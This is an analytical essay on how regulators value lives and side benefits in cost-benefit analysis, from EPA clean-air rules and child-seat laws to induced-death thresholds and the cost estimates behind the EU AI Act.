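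In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on deaths from two air pollutants, fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. After criticism, the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said it would still consider lives saved when setting limits (ABC News, 2026). Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, replied that costs are uncertain too. The EPA's analysis of a rule on gas turbines still priced the costs and discussed their uncertainty in six lines. Hubbell and Krupnick also noted that the agency had published ranges for its health estimates for decades. Deaths without a money value add nothing to the total benefits in dollars, even if officials consider them when setting limits. If agencies treated AI rules the same way, few would have any priced health benefits, because the deaths an AI rule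 prevents are harder to estimate than deaths from air pollution.

### Small risks spread over many people

In the 2003 Circular, OMB warns agencies that the VSL does not apply to identifiable people or to very large changes in an individual's risk. This is because of how economists measure it. Kniesner and Viscusi define the VSL as the local rate at which people trade risk against money, meaning the rate near the risks they already face. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of one in 10,000 would, at the same rate, pay $1 million to remove a risk of one in ten, which is more than most households could ever raise. If a company offered the same person money to accept a one-in-ten risk, the person might refuse any sum. One price can serve for both removing and accepting a small risk because the amounts people would pay and accept are close, but they are far apart for large risks.

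Governments will spend far more to rescue an identifiable person, such as a trapped miner, than to prevent one expected death among thousands of miners, and few voters object. Viscusi and Aldy, who reviewed the market evidence, say the benefit of a safety policy is the lower risk of death people have beforehand, not the value of the lives it turns out to have saved.

Some AI rules fit these conditions well. A rule that made medical chatbots slightly more accurate, or driverless cars slightly less likely to crash, would cut a small risk for millions of people whom nobody could identify in advance. The VSL fits badly once a company knows that a particular user is in danger, because the risk is then large and falls on a known person. It also reflects only what people would pay to reduce their own risk, so it leaves out what they would pay to avoid everyone dying together. That omission matters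 most when the risk is human extinction.

The cause of death can also affect how much people will pay to avoid it. EPA economists concluded in a 2010 paper that people will pay more to avoid dying of cancer than of other causes, partly because of the long illness and the dread. People may likewise pay more to avoid a death caused by an AI system than one caused by a fall at work, but wage studies mostly reflect workplace accidents, so they cannot show whether this is true.

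### Three values for the child-seat result

Child-seat laws cut a very small risk for millions of children, so the VSL is appropriate for valuing the deaths they prevented. A value of $10 million keeps the arithmetic simple and is close to the $10.2 million DOT used for 2017, the year of Nickerson and Solomon's estimates. At that value, preventing the 57 deaths is worth $570 million.

An analyst could price the 8,000 missing births the same way, as 8,000 lives. The loss would then be $80 billion, or 140 times the value of preventing the deaths.

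An analyst could instead count only what the parents lost. Suppose the law adds $10,000 to the cost of having a third child, mostly for a bigger car. A couple who value the child at $15,000, after every other cost of raising it, would still have it. Only couples who value it at less than $10,000 would be deterred, so no deterred family loses more than $10,000, and the 8,000 families together lose at most $80 million. If their valuations were spread evenly between zero and $10,000, they would lose $40 million in total.

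| What the analyst counts | Value in 2017 | Deaths prevented minus this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing births priced as lives | $80 billion | −$79.4 billion |
| Parents' loss from the missing births | At most $80 million | At least +$490 million |

An analyst who values each missing birth at more than about $71,000 ($570 million divided by 8,000) will conclude that the laws did more harm than good, even before counting the money they cost. That threshold is only 0.7 percent of the VSL.

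Families who comply with the laws also pay. The laws cut the birth rate of affected mothers by roughly 8 percent, so for each birth prevented, about twelve affected mothers had a third child, or around 100,000 families in all. If half of them spent an extra $10,000, the total would be $500 million, enough to cancel the $490 million in the table. Parents of one or two children have to buy seats too. Jones and Ziebarth's figure of $767 million a year for seats alone exceeds the value of the deaths prevented.

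When the analyst counts only parents' losses, the result is fairly close to zero, and fewer injuries or a higher VSL could make it positive. At HHS's VSL of $14.1 million, the 57 deaths are valued at about $800 million. If the analyst counts missing births as lost lives, the loss is so large that no plausible figure for injuries, seats or cars could reverse it.

### Why the parents' loss may be larger or smaller

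The $10,000 limit on each family's loss assumes that couples choose well. Nickerson and Solomon were puzzled that the price of a larger car could deter anyone from having a third child, because it is small next to the cost of raising one. They suggested that many couples may be almost indifferent about a third child, in which case the true loss is far below $80 million. They also suggested that people may give more weight to an immediate cost than to a distant one. Couples who decide that way might later wish they had bought the car, and their loss could then exceed $10,000. Finally, Nickerson and Solomon suggested that the car gives couples a polite reason for a decision they made on other grounds, in which case the law cost them nothing.

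Some couples may overestimate the cost of complying. A couple who doesn't know that three narrow seats, costing about $150 in total, would fit in their present car may decide against having a child they value at $9,000. The limit still holds, because it depends on what couples believe complying will cost.

Willingness to pay also reflects ability to pay. A couple with no savings or access to credit may want a third child very much but be unable to find $10,000, so the method would record their loss as small. Grandparents, siblings and perhaps future taxpayers also lose something when a couple stops at two children, and the parents' valuation includes these losses only as far as the parents care about them.

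### People who never exist

Better data would narrow the range for the parents' loss but would not help in choosing between $80 million and $80 billion. That choice depends on whether policy should count it as a loss when a person who would have had a good life never comes into existence.

The case for counting people who are never born because of a rule starts from the fact that most people are glad to be alive. A child born in 2017 could expect nearly 80 years of life, probably worth living, and a rule that prevents the birth leaves the world without that good. Philosophers call this idea the total view because it adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. Its defenders point out that nearly everyone already gives possible people some weight. If a couple knew that any child they conceived would live in constant agony, most people would count that as a strong reason not to conceive.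 It would be odd to count a bad life against a birth but not a good life in its favor.

The opposing view is that a loss has to be a loss for somebody. A child who dies in a crash loses their life, but when a couple stops at two children, the only people who lose anything are the couple and others who wanted a third. A reader made this objection in a comment on economist Scott Sumner's Econlib (2021) post about the child-seat result, and called it nonsensical to count hypothetical children. When Sumner asked why, another reader, Dylan, answered that billions of children could be conceived each year and are not. If each one counted, contraception and even abstinence would be wrong.

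Someone who holds the total view can reply that people may choose not to have a child even if the missing life counts as a loss. Parents' freedom, health and money can outweigh the good of another life, and a government can admit that the children would have been happy without having to force anyone to have them. A government that writes car-seat rules is in a different position from a couple deciding whether to have a child, because it raises the price of a child the couple wants.

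The size of the numbers is a more practical difficulty. Americans had about 3.9 million babies in 2017. At $10 million each, they would be worth $39 trillion, about twice the value of everything the country produced that year. If agencies adopted that price, they would have to judge mortgage rules and school hours almost entirely by their effect on the birth rate. This is partly because the VSL is the wrong price even if missing people count. It measures what living people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of death, and people who never exist can't pay for anything. The total view needs a separate figure for starting a life, and economists have no agreed way to estimate one.

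Agencies usually add up what existing people would pay, which values a missing birth by the parents' loss. An agency can report that figure together with the number of missing births and the $71,000 at which the sign changes, so that readers with a different ethical view can see whether their view changes the result. The dispute does not affect people who will be born whether or not the rule passes, so both sides count the death of such a person that an AI safety rule prevents in 2060.

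### How lost income could cause deaths

A family that pays for a larger car has less money for everything else, including other safety measures. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that generally favours less regulation, summarises work by James Broughel and W. Kip Viscusi that applies this reasoning to regulation. The argument is that compliance costs lower people's incomes, people then spend less on their health, and some die as a result. A safety rule that costs enough could therefore kill more people than it saves. The induced-death threshold is the amount of lost income thought to cause one extra death.

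Economists can derive the threshold from the VSL. People who behave as the theory assumes keep buying safety until avoiding one more expected death would cost them the VSL. If the VSL is $10 million, a fall of $10 million in spending on safety leads to one extra death. People do not take a loss of income entirely out of safety, however. If they spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on it, society has to lose $100 million in income before safety spending falls by $10 million:

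threshold = VSL ÷ share of extra income spent on safety = $10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million

*Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) puts the threshold at $99.3 million. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) gives a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million for 2019, with a midpoint of $108.5 million. DOT's VSL for 2019 was $10.9 million, so the midpoint corresponds to a share of about 10 percent, and the low and high ends of the range to about 13 and 8 percent. At HHS's current VSL and a share of 10 percent, the threshold would be $141 million. For a given share, a higher VSL implies fewer deaths per dollar of cost.

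### Broughel's example of an AI rule

Broughel applied the idea to AI in *Important question*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute piece about how many people new AI regulations will kill. He was responding to a draft OMB memorandum that told federal agencies to assess the AI systems they use. He argued that every rule that imposes costs affects the risk of death, even rules unrelated to saving lives, and that agencies should count these effects in their assessments.

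His example is an invented rule that costs $1 billion today and saves 50 lives in five years' time. With a threshold of $75 million, the cost causes about 13 deaths:

$1 billion ÷ $75 million = 13.3

The rule only causes deaths until the fifth year, when it saves 50 people, more than it has killed. Broughel next supposes that $750 million of the cost would otherwise have been invested at 7 percent a year and the other $250 million spent on consumption. The lost investment grows each year, so the number of deaths grows too, though more slowly, because the threshold rises by 2 percent a year as people get richer. After about ten years, he writes, the deaths equal the 50 lives saved, and from then on the rule has made people less safe on balance.

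The stated figures don't produce that result. The lost consumption causes 3.3 deaths. The lost investment causes ten at first, and that number grows by a factor of 1.07/1.02, or about 4.9 percent, each year. After *t* years the total is:

deaths = 3.3 + 10 × (1.07/1.02)^t

This gives about 19 deaths after ten years and does not reach 50 until roughly year 32. For the reversal to come after ten years, the lost investments would have had to earn about 19 percent a year.

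Other assumptions delay the reversal further or remove it. The $75 million threshold is below the whole range that Broughel and Viscusi published in 2021. At their midpoint of $108.5 million, the rule causes about nine deaths at first, and the reversal comes after about 40 years. The example also assumes that investors would have reinvested all their returns for decades. If they had instead spent the 7 percent return each year, the extra deaths would total about 38 no matter how much time passed, and the rule would never cause more deaths than it prevented.

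Broughel's concern about investment has support in mainstream economics. In comments to OMB on the 2023 draft of the Circular, Broughel (2023) stressed the return on investments that a regulation displaces, and argued that the usual discount rate hides a rule's true effects. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the same draft for OMB, agreed in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that displaced investment needs to be treated separately when taxes and other distortions push the return on capital above the rate at which people discount the future. The standard method, the shadow price of capital, converts each lost dollar of investment into the consumption it would have produced. In Broughel's example, a dollar that earns 7 percent forever is worth $2.33 at a discount rate of 3 percent. The cost of the rule then rises from $1 billion to $2 billion, and the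 deaths it causes rise from 13 to about 27. Discounted at the same rate, the 50 lives saved in five years' time count as about 43 today, so the rule still saves more people than it kills.

### The evidence that lost income kills

Richer people live longer on average, but that alone doesn't show that a loss of income shortens lives. Poor health also lowers income by keeping people from working, and education may improve both. Researchers who estimate the threshold directly from data on income and mortality have to separate these effects. *Death by Regulation* argues for the indirect method, which starts from the VSL, for this reason. But the indirect method assumes that changes in income change the risk of death, so it is not evidence that they do.

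One way to test the link is to find people whose incomes differed for reasons unrelated to their health. The reference list of *Death by Regulation* includes such a study, Stephen Snyder and William Evans's *The Impact of Income on Mortality* (2002). When Congress corrected a mistake in the formula for Social Security pensions, Americans born just after the start of 1917 received noticeably smaller pensions than those born just before. Snyder and Evans found that the group with the larger pensions had the higher death rate. They suggested that people with smaller pensions did more part-time work after retiring, and that moderate work was good for their health.

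That result weakens the case for the threshold, but it concerns Americans past retirement age, whose government already paid for most of their health care. A working family that loses its health insurance could respond quite differently. A single threshold for every rule ignores who bears the cost, which a better test for AI rules would consider. If developers absorb the cost, the loss falls mainly on shareholders, who tend to be well off and are unlikely to give up a doctor's visit. But if developers raise prices, some of the loss reaches poorer customers.

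The share of income that people spend on safety is also hard to estimate. Much health spending relieves pain or treats minor illness and has little effect on the risk of death. People also spend extra income on things that increase the risk, such as alcohol, motorcycles and long car journeys. If the net share were 5 percent instead of 10, the threshold would double and the estimated deaths would halve.

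Broughel himself doubts the VSL. The summary of his *Rethinking the Value of Life* says that the measure has several conceptual problems, some of which affect any attempt to price such things by what consumers will pay. The indirect method calculates its threshold by dividing the VSL, so any flaw in the VSL also affects the threshold.

### Where the threshold is useful

Even if lost income does cause deaths, an analyst should not add them to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A family that loses $1,000 might cut its spending on safety by $100 and its other spending by $900. The analysis already counts the full $1,000, so adding the deaths that result from the $100 cut would count that part of the loss twice. If 10 percent of losses come out of safety spending, the deaths induced by a $1 billion rule, valued at the VSL, always come to $100 million, which the $1 billion already includes.

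The induced-death threshold is also a much weaker test than the VSL. Broughel's rule costs $20 million for each life saved, so it passes his threshold of $75 million. But at HHS's value of $14.1 million per life, the 50 lives it saves are worth $705 million, almost $300 million less than the rule costs. It therefore fails an ordinary cost-benefit test unless other benefits make up the difference. Any rule whose only benefit is fewer deaths fails the ordinary test once it costs more than $14.1 million per life saved, far below the induced-death threshold.

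The same calculation gives a different answer for the many AI rules that are not meant to save lives. Broughel is right that such a rule could still cause deaths by making people poorer. A transparency rule that cost $1 billion would cause about 13 deaths on his figures, or about seven with a threshold of $141 million. Those deaths are a reason to examine the cost closely, which a cost-benefit analysis does anyway. But they don't show that the rule is bad, because spending $1 billion on anything other than safety would have the same effect.

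The threshold is most useful when the law stops an agency from weighing costs against benefits. As EPA notes, some American environmental laws prohibit cost-benefit analysis, including the part of the Clean Air Act that covers national air quality standards. An agency that may consider only health could still ask whether a rule's cost would harm health more than the rule protects it. An agency would be in a similar position under an AI statute that required it to consider only safety.

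## Should side benefits count on the same terms as countervailing risks?

OMB expects agencies to look as hard for side effects that favour a rule as for those that count against it, such as harm to people's health caused by the rule's cost. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies must apply the same standards of information and analysis to side benefits and countervailing risks as to direct benefits and costs. They should put a money value on these side effects where they can, give physical quantities where they can't, and otherwise describe them in words. They can skip effects that are minor or highly speculative, and should give priority to any that might change which option ranks best.

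Under the imagined rule that makes developers submit AI models for outside testing, an analyst might subtract something for the risk that testers leak private data, because one such leak has happened elsewhere. Equally thin evidence should then be enough to add something for the chance that testers notice unrelated faults. If the analyst wants a careful study before counting that benefit, the same standard should apply to the risk of leaks.

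The Circular does not settle whether side benefits can justify a rule that would fail without them. Economists, lawyers and officials have argued about that question mainly in relation to air pollution.

### *Risk versus Risk* and its critics

In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that regulators should behave more like doctors, who weigh a drug's side effects before prescribing it. They sorted these effects by whether the harm and the people harmed stay the same:

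| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same harm | Drivers with seat belts drive faster and crash more often | Recycling lead batteries exposes people near smelters to lead |
| Different harm | Unchlorinated water spares drinkers some cancers but exposes them to microbes | Lighter cars pollute less but protect people worse in crashes |

The top row lists offsetting effects. The studies of belt laws found little sign of the first, but the other three come from case studies or examples in the book.

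Graham and Wiener acknowledged that a rule could also reduce risks it did not target, but they expected this to be rarer than countervailing risks. They reasoned that a well-organised group persuades officials to reduce a risk it faces, and the remedy moves the risk onto people who take no part in the discussion and whom officials have little reason to protect. They argued that no similar pressure produces side benefits, and that an official who foresaw one would either seek political support from the people who gained or trim the rule to avoid giving something away.

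Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), rejected each step. The political story explains only the risks that move to other people, those in the right-hand column of the table. Industry and campaign groups usually both take part in a regulatory fight, so fewer interests go unrepresented than the story implies. A group lobbying for a rule should also prefer one with side benefits, because the people who gain become allies. Officials often cannot remove a side benefit even if they want to. For example, a strict limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants can also reduce greenhouse gases, and it would be hard to keep the first effect without the second.

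Rascoff and Revesz accused scholars, judges and White House reviewers of looking only for harmful side effects. They thought that agencies, absorbed in their own missions, overlooked both harmful and beneficial ones. Their evidence included seventeen bills in the Congress of 1995 and 1996 that mentioned "substitution risks", the new dangers a rule might create. The regulatory reform bills they examined contained no matching requirement to consider side benefits. In 1992 OIRA had suspended its review of a workplace rule covering more than 600 air contaminants, because the cost might lower workers' incomes and so damage their health. It backed down when senators objected. Congress's auditors later found that OIRA had misused the argument to avoid a legal ban on cost-benefit analysis.

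This is good evidence that attention was one-sided, but Rascoff and Revesz never counted how often each kind of side effect occurs. They relied on symmetry and on examples, such as limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. They also overstated the neglect of side benefits. They wrote that these had not yet figured in regulatory practice, but the EPA was already pricing them in clean-air rules. Their main conclusion still holds, because an analyst who looks for both kinds of effect does not need to know in advance which is more common.

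The two sides have since come close to agreeing. Graham headed OIRA when OMB issued the 2003 Circular with its equal-standards rule, and Revesz headed it when OMB issued the 2023 edition. Hubbell and Krupnick report that in 2024 Graham and Wiener recommended that agencies estimate the full range of a rule's effects, good and bad.

### Fine particles in clean-air rules

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. They form partly from other pollutants, so a rule aimed at something else often reduces them too. *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020) examines 48 major clean-air rules that the EPA issued between 1997 and 2019 and for which it put a dollar value on at least some benefits. On average, side benefits made up 46 percent of the dollar value of a rule's benefits. Reductions in fine particles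 accounted for 96 percent of the value of all the side benefits.

Half of the 48 rules would have cost more than their monetized benefits if the EPA had counted only the pollutant each rule targeted. Five cost more even with all monetized benefits included, so side benefits changed the result for about nineteen. The analyses sometimes included countervailing risks too. For a 2010 rule on cement plants, the EPA counted the carbon dioxide emissions from the extra electricity the plants would use to comply.

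Aldy and colleagues had to decide which benefits each rule targeted, and some of their choices were debatable. They treated fuel savings as a targeted benefit of the joint standards for car emissions and fuel economy. Treating those savings as side benefits would have moved about $130 billion out of the targeted category.

The gap between targeted and side benefits was widest for toxic pollutants such as mercury. In 2011 the EPA estimated that its rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants would cost $9.6 billion a year. It could price only $4 million to $6 million a year of benefits from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves. Side benefits, mostly from fine particles, raised total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year.

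These figures depend as much on what economists can measure as on what the rule did. Researchers have followed millions of people exposed to fine particles and can estimate the deaths. They have much less evidence on how low doses of mercury affect people, and methods for pricing that harm are recent. A small dollar benefit from reducing the targeted pollutant can therefore mean either that the pollutant does little harm or that nobody has managed to value the harm.

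### Can side benefits alone justify a rule?

In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's (2023) comments on OMB's 2023 draft, Daren Bakst argued that side benefits cannot justify a rule. Congress gives the EPA power over toxic pollutants in one section of the Clean Air Act and over common pollutants such as particles in others. If an agency can justify a toxics rule by the particles it removes, Bakst argued, then authority to regulate one thing lets it regulate anything. He noted that the EPA had proposed a stricter version of the mercury rule that year without putting a dollar value on any benefit from reducing toxic pollutants. In his view, a rule whose benefits all come from reducing particles is really a particle rule, and the agency should compare it with other ways of reducing particles.

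The objection combines a legal question with an economic one. A statute determines whether an agency has the power to act, while a cost-benefit analysis estimates whether people would be better off if it did. Bakst's argument is strong if the target is only a pretext, but weaker when an agency clearly has the power to regulate mercury and must decide how strictly, because each option will remove some particles whatever Congress intended.

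The courts have not resolved the legal question. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power plants. *The Case for Co-Benefits*, a post by the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, argues that Justice Scalia's opinion requires the agency to look beyond the substance it is regulating. But the Court expressly declined to decide whether the EPA could count side benefits when deciding whether to regulate.

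Aldy and colleagues answered critics who claimed that a separate particle rule would be cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mercury rule costs $100 million and also removes 1,000 tonnes of particles, which a particle rule could remove for $60 million. Switching to the particle rule saves $40 million but gives up the mercury reduction, so it is worthwhile only if that reduction is worth less than $40 million. The critics' argument therefore fails if they ignore the mercury. It also fails if the agency never issues the particle rule. In April 2020 the EPA proposed to leave the national particle standard unchanged, and in May it withdrew its finding that regulating mercury from power plants was "appropriate and necessary", after leaving out the particle benefits.

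The EPA did not apply that approach consistently. In 2020 it also issued a joint rule with the Department of Transportation on car emissions and fuel economy, and counted changes in traffic deaths and congestion, though neither was the rule's purpose. If a statute's purpose limits what an agency can count, it should exclude countervailing risks as well as side benefits. Administrations of both parties have been selective. The Biden administration repealed a 2020 requirement that the EPA present targeted benefits separately, but it quietly limited its own reliance on side benefits in some rules, according to *Agency Use of Indirect Benefits to Justify Regulation*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*.

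### When an analyst counts the same benefit twice

Critics also say that the EPA counts particle reductions that other rules already require. Whether this is true depends on the baseline. Suppose an existing rule makes a power plant cut its particle emissions from 130 tonnes a year to 100, and a new mercury rule then makes it install equipment that catches another 20 tonnes.

If the plant keeps its old controls running, it emits 80 tonnes, and the mercury rule has a side benefit of 20 tonnes. But the plant could turn down its old controls until it emits the legal limit of 100 tonnes, which economists call "regulatory rebound". The side benefit is then zero, though the plant saves some money on the old controls, which reduces the cost of the mercury rule. An analyst who measures from the original 130 tonnes and credits the mercury rule with a cut of 50 double-counts 30 tonnes, because the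 assessment of the earlier rule already included them.

To avoid the first mistake, analysts have to predict how firms will respond. The EPA's guidelines guard against the second by telling analysts to assume full compliance with existing rules. Neither mistake is a reason to exclude side benefits altogether. If the plant does emit less, leaving out the 20 tonnes would understate what the rule achieved.

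### The EPA's decision of January 2026

The EPA's analysis of a rule on gas-burning turbines, released on 12 January 2026, included the decision to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026).

The EPA's main reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen and the effects of further cuts are less certain. It objected to presenting single estimates and said it would resume assigning money values when it was confident in its models. It also questioned whether cuts below the national standards for the two pollutants bring any benefit, and complained that cuts in these pollutants accounted for most or all of the monetized benefits of rules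 aimed at something else. This last point is unrelated to precision, and the new policy goes much further than the complaint requires, because it removes the money value even when a rule targets fine particles.

Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, replied that the National Academies and the EPA's own scientific advisers had repeatedly reviewed and supported the agency's methods. For the 2024 version of the turbine rule, the EPA used two studies of fine particles and mortality, one covering 1.6 million adults and the other 68.5 million Medicare enrollees, according to *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* in Issues in Science and Technology. Because the studies gave different death rates, the EPA published a low and a high estimate.

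The scientific dispute is sharpest over further particle cuts where the air is already clean. A speaker in *Re-Considering Co-Benefits in Environmental Regulation*, a podcast from the Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project, criticised the Obama administration for valuing all particle cuts equally. The national standard was then 12 micrograms per cubic metre, which the EPA had chosen partly because it was below the lowest level at which key studies had found harm. Hubbell and Krupnick answered that the standard is a policy choice, not a level below which harm stops. Later studies have found deaths at lower concentrations, and in 2024 the EPA tightened the standard to 9. The agency has acknowledged uncertainty about the size of the effect below 8, which is a reason to publish a wide range of estimates for the cleanest places, with a lower bound of zero if the evidence allows it,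 but not to drop the estimates for dirtier air.

The 2024 standard also shows how much uncertainty a decision can bear. The EPA estimated net benefits of $22 billion to $46 billion in 2032 against compliance costs of $590 million, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*. The agency expected the standard to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths that year. At the value of $12 million per statistical life that the EPA has used recently, the standard pays for itself if it prevents about 50:

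$590 million ÷ $12 million = 49

An analyst who distrusts the estimate of 4,500 can still ask whether the true number is likely to be below 50.

The decision may change few rules directly. By law the EPA cannot consider cost when it sets the national standards. Jeff Holmstead, a senior air official under President George W. Bush, told Axios that recent administrations had mostly used the dollar estimates of benefits to win support for rules they had already chosen. But the EPA has since also failed to estimate the lost health benefits in two other cases, when it proposed weaker limits on a carcinogen from plants that sterilise medical equipment and when it adopted weaker standards for waste incinerators than it had proposed in 2024.

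### Limits that count only costs

Executive Order 14192, which requires ten repeals and offsetting savings for each new rule, limits costs without regard to benefits. Clark (2025), then OIRA's acting head, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* to count as costs only what they have traditionally counted as costs. If an agency has always counted the medical bills that a safety rule prevents as a benefit, those savings remain a benefit and do not reduce the cost it has to offset. Clark gave fuel savings from energy-efficiency rules as another example of a benefit.

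Suppose a rule costs $100 million, prevents $300 million of harm and, as a side benefit, saves $50 million in medical bills. The public gains a net $250 million, but the agency still has to find $100 million in savings elsewhere. If a later administration repeals the rule, the agency earns a $100 million credit while the public loses a net $250 million.

When a rule permits something that an earlier rule had prevented, agencies count the resulting gains to buyers and sellers, minus fixed costs, as savings that can offset costs. They do not count prevented harm in this way. For example, they would count the value to patients of lifting a ban on a type of medical AI, but not the injuries prevented by requiring safety tests for the same product.

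Two details could matter for AI rules. Clark told agencies to follow their past practice when an effect could be either a benefit or a negative cost, but few agencies have any past practice with AI. A rule can also be exempt from the order if its "primary direct benefit" is better national or homeland security and the agency and OIRA agree that the usual procedure would be impracticable or against the public interest. A rule that improves national security only as a side benefit would not qualify.

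Clark also reminded agencies that the 1993 order still requires them to weigh benefits against costs, so a rule now faces two tests. A rule whose benefits far exceed its costs can still stall because the agency has nothing left to repeal. Judging repeals by cost alone can also lead to bad ones. Hubbell and Krupnick recalled that, during the first Trump administration, their institute found that cost savings alone favoured repealing a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas sites, but that the repeal would leave society worse off once the lost benefits were included. The European Commission's estimates for the 2026 amendment to its AI Act also counted savings but not lost benefits.

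### Side benefits an AI safety rule might have

No agency appears to have put a dollar value on the side benefits of an AI safety rule the way the EPA did for fine particles. Most of the evidence comes from other fields.

A duty to report serious AI accidents is meant to let officials respond to them. The reports could also help insurers set prices, warn other developers about faults, and show later analysts how often each kind of harm occurs. Experience with air pollution suggests that such data can be valuable in unforeseen ways. When Congress passed a programme against acid rain in 1990, few people realised that most of its priced benefits would come from reducing fine particles, because much of the health research came later. California now requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state will not publish its first summaries until 2027.

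Publishing data on bad outcomes can also do harm. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for individual heart surgeons in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite (2003) found that hospitals and surgeons became choosier about whom they operated on, and that sicker patients fared worse. AI developers with a public accident record might similarly withdraw from medicine or other fields where failures are likely. An agency that relied on incident reports would also collect good evidence about the harm AI does and almost none about its benefits. Rascoff and Revesz noticed this imbalance in drug regulation, where companies must report serious adverse reactions quickly but nobody has to report an unexpected cure.

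The evidence for better security is stronger. A rule that makes developers guard their models against theft should also protect customers' data stored on the same systems. The closest precedent is the American state laws that require companies to tell people when hackers have taken their data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states that adopted these laws at different times and found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 percent. An analyst of an AI rule would have to exclude protection that already exists. Leading developers have strong commercial reasons to protect their models, and privacy laws already cover much of the customer data, so the extra gain might be small.

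Supporters of AI regulation often argue that it will speed adoption by increasing trust in the technology. If so, people would receive the benefits of AI sooner, and an analyst who counts delays as a cost should count this gain too. Surveys support only part of the argument. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 70 percent thought AI needed regulation. Fewer than half were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66 percent already used AI regularly. Distrust has evidently not stopped most of these people from using AI, though it may matter more to hospitals and banks. A survey also cannot show whether a particular rule would change anyone's behaviour.

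Wider use is a benefit only if the people who adopt AI gain from it. People may stop checking a model's answers once they see that it has passed an official test, just as Viscusi thought some parents relied too much on child-resistant caps. An analysis that counts the gains from faster adoption should also count any harm that results.

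## What did governments count when they assessed AI rules?

Governments that assessed AI rules between 2021 and 2025 estimated what firms would spend and sometimes the monetary value of a side benefit, but they described most of the protection in words. Unlike officials who assessed clean-air rules, they rarely had an estimate of how many deaths a rule would prevent.

| Assessment | Priced | Described in words | What became of the rule |
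|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 | Developers' cost of complying and of proving it | Safety, rights, trust, wider use of AI, jobs, energy use | Law since August 2024, partly postponed in 2026 |
| EU liability rules for AI, 2022 | Market growth, insurance premiums, cost of proving a claim | Compensation that victims would otherwise miss | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| UK options for AI regulation, 2023 | Lost AI sales, firms' costs, gains from trust, regulators' budgets | Harm prevented, trade | Neither option adopted at the time |
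| California rules on automated decisions, 2024–25 | Firms' costs, cybercrime losses avoided | Privacy, fairness | In force since January 2026, after narrowing |
| Amendment to the EU AI Act, 2025 | Savings to firms and authorities | Delay in protection | In force since July 2026, after changes |

### The AI Act in 2021

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, bans a few uses of the technology and places duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before proposing it in April 2021, the European Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to duties for every AI system. It chose duties for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

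Staff built this estimate from a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop. Checking its data, documenting it and informing its users would cost about €10,800. They assumed that firms would do about a third of this work without a law, which left €6,000 to €7,000, and they rounded that up to 4 to 5 percent of the development cost. They then took the highest forecast of European AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, and assumed that high-risk systems would make up 5 to 15 percent of it:

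€65 billion × 4 to 5 percent × 5 to 15 percent = €130 million to €490 million

Outside checks on some of the systems would add about €100 million.

Commission staff left several costs out of the total. They excluded the €10,733 it can cost to make a system accurate and robust, because a careful firm would spend that anyway. They estimated that human oversight would cost a system's users €5,000 to €8,000 a year, but did not add this up across systems. They also omitted the cost of setting up a quality management system, a company-wide procedure for controlling how products are made. *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that often opposes technology regulation, put that cost at hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that most AI companies already had such a system and that counting it would be misleading. That is plausible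 for medical device makers but doubtful for young software companies.

The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, reached a far higher figure. It reported that the Act would add 17 percent to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The 17 percent comes from adding up every requirement for a firm that starts with nothing in place:

€2,763 + €4,390 + €3,627 + €10,733 + €7,764 = €29,277, or 17 percent of €170,000

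The highest investment forecasts for 2021 to 2025 total about €182 billion, 17 percent of which is €31 billion. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that helped write the Commission's supporting study, objected that the main costs apply only to high-risk systems and that the calculation ignored what firms already do. If a tenth of systems were high-risk, the same calculation would give about €3 billion over five years. Using a lower set of forecasts from the Commission's own assessment, which total €79 billion, would reduce the estimate to about €1.3 billion.

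The share of high-risk systems was a guess, because legislators had not yet settled the list. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* that the Act's definition was too broad for the Commission's assumption of about 10 percent, and asked for a substitute assessment. A share of 30 percent would double the top of the Commission's cost range to nearly €1 billion. A wider definition would also protect more people, but the assessment did not quantify protection, so raising the share could only make the Act look worse.

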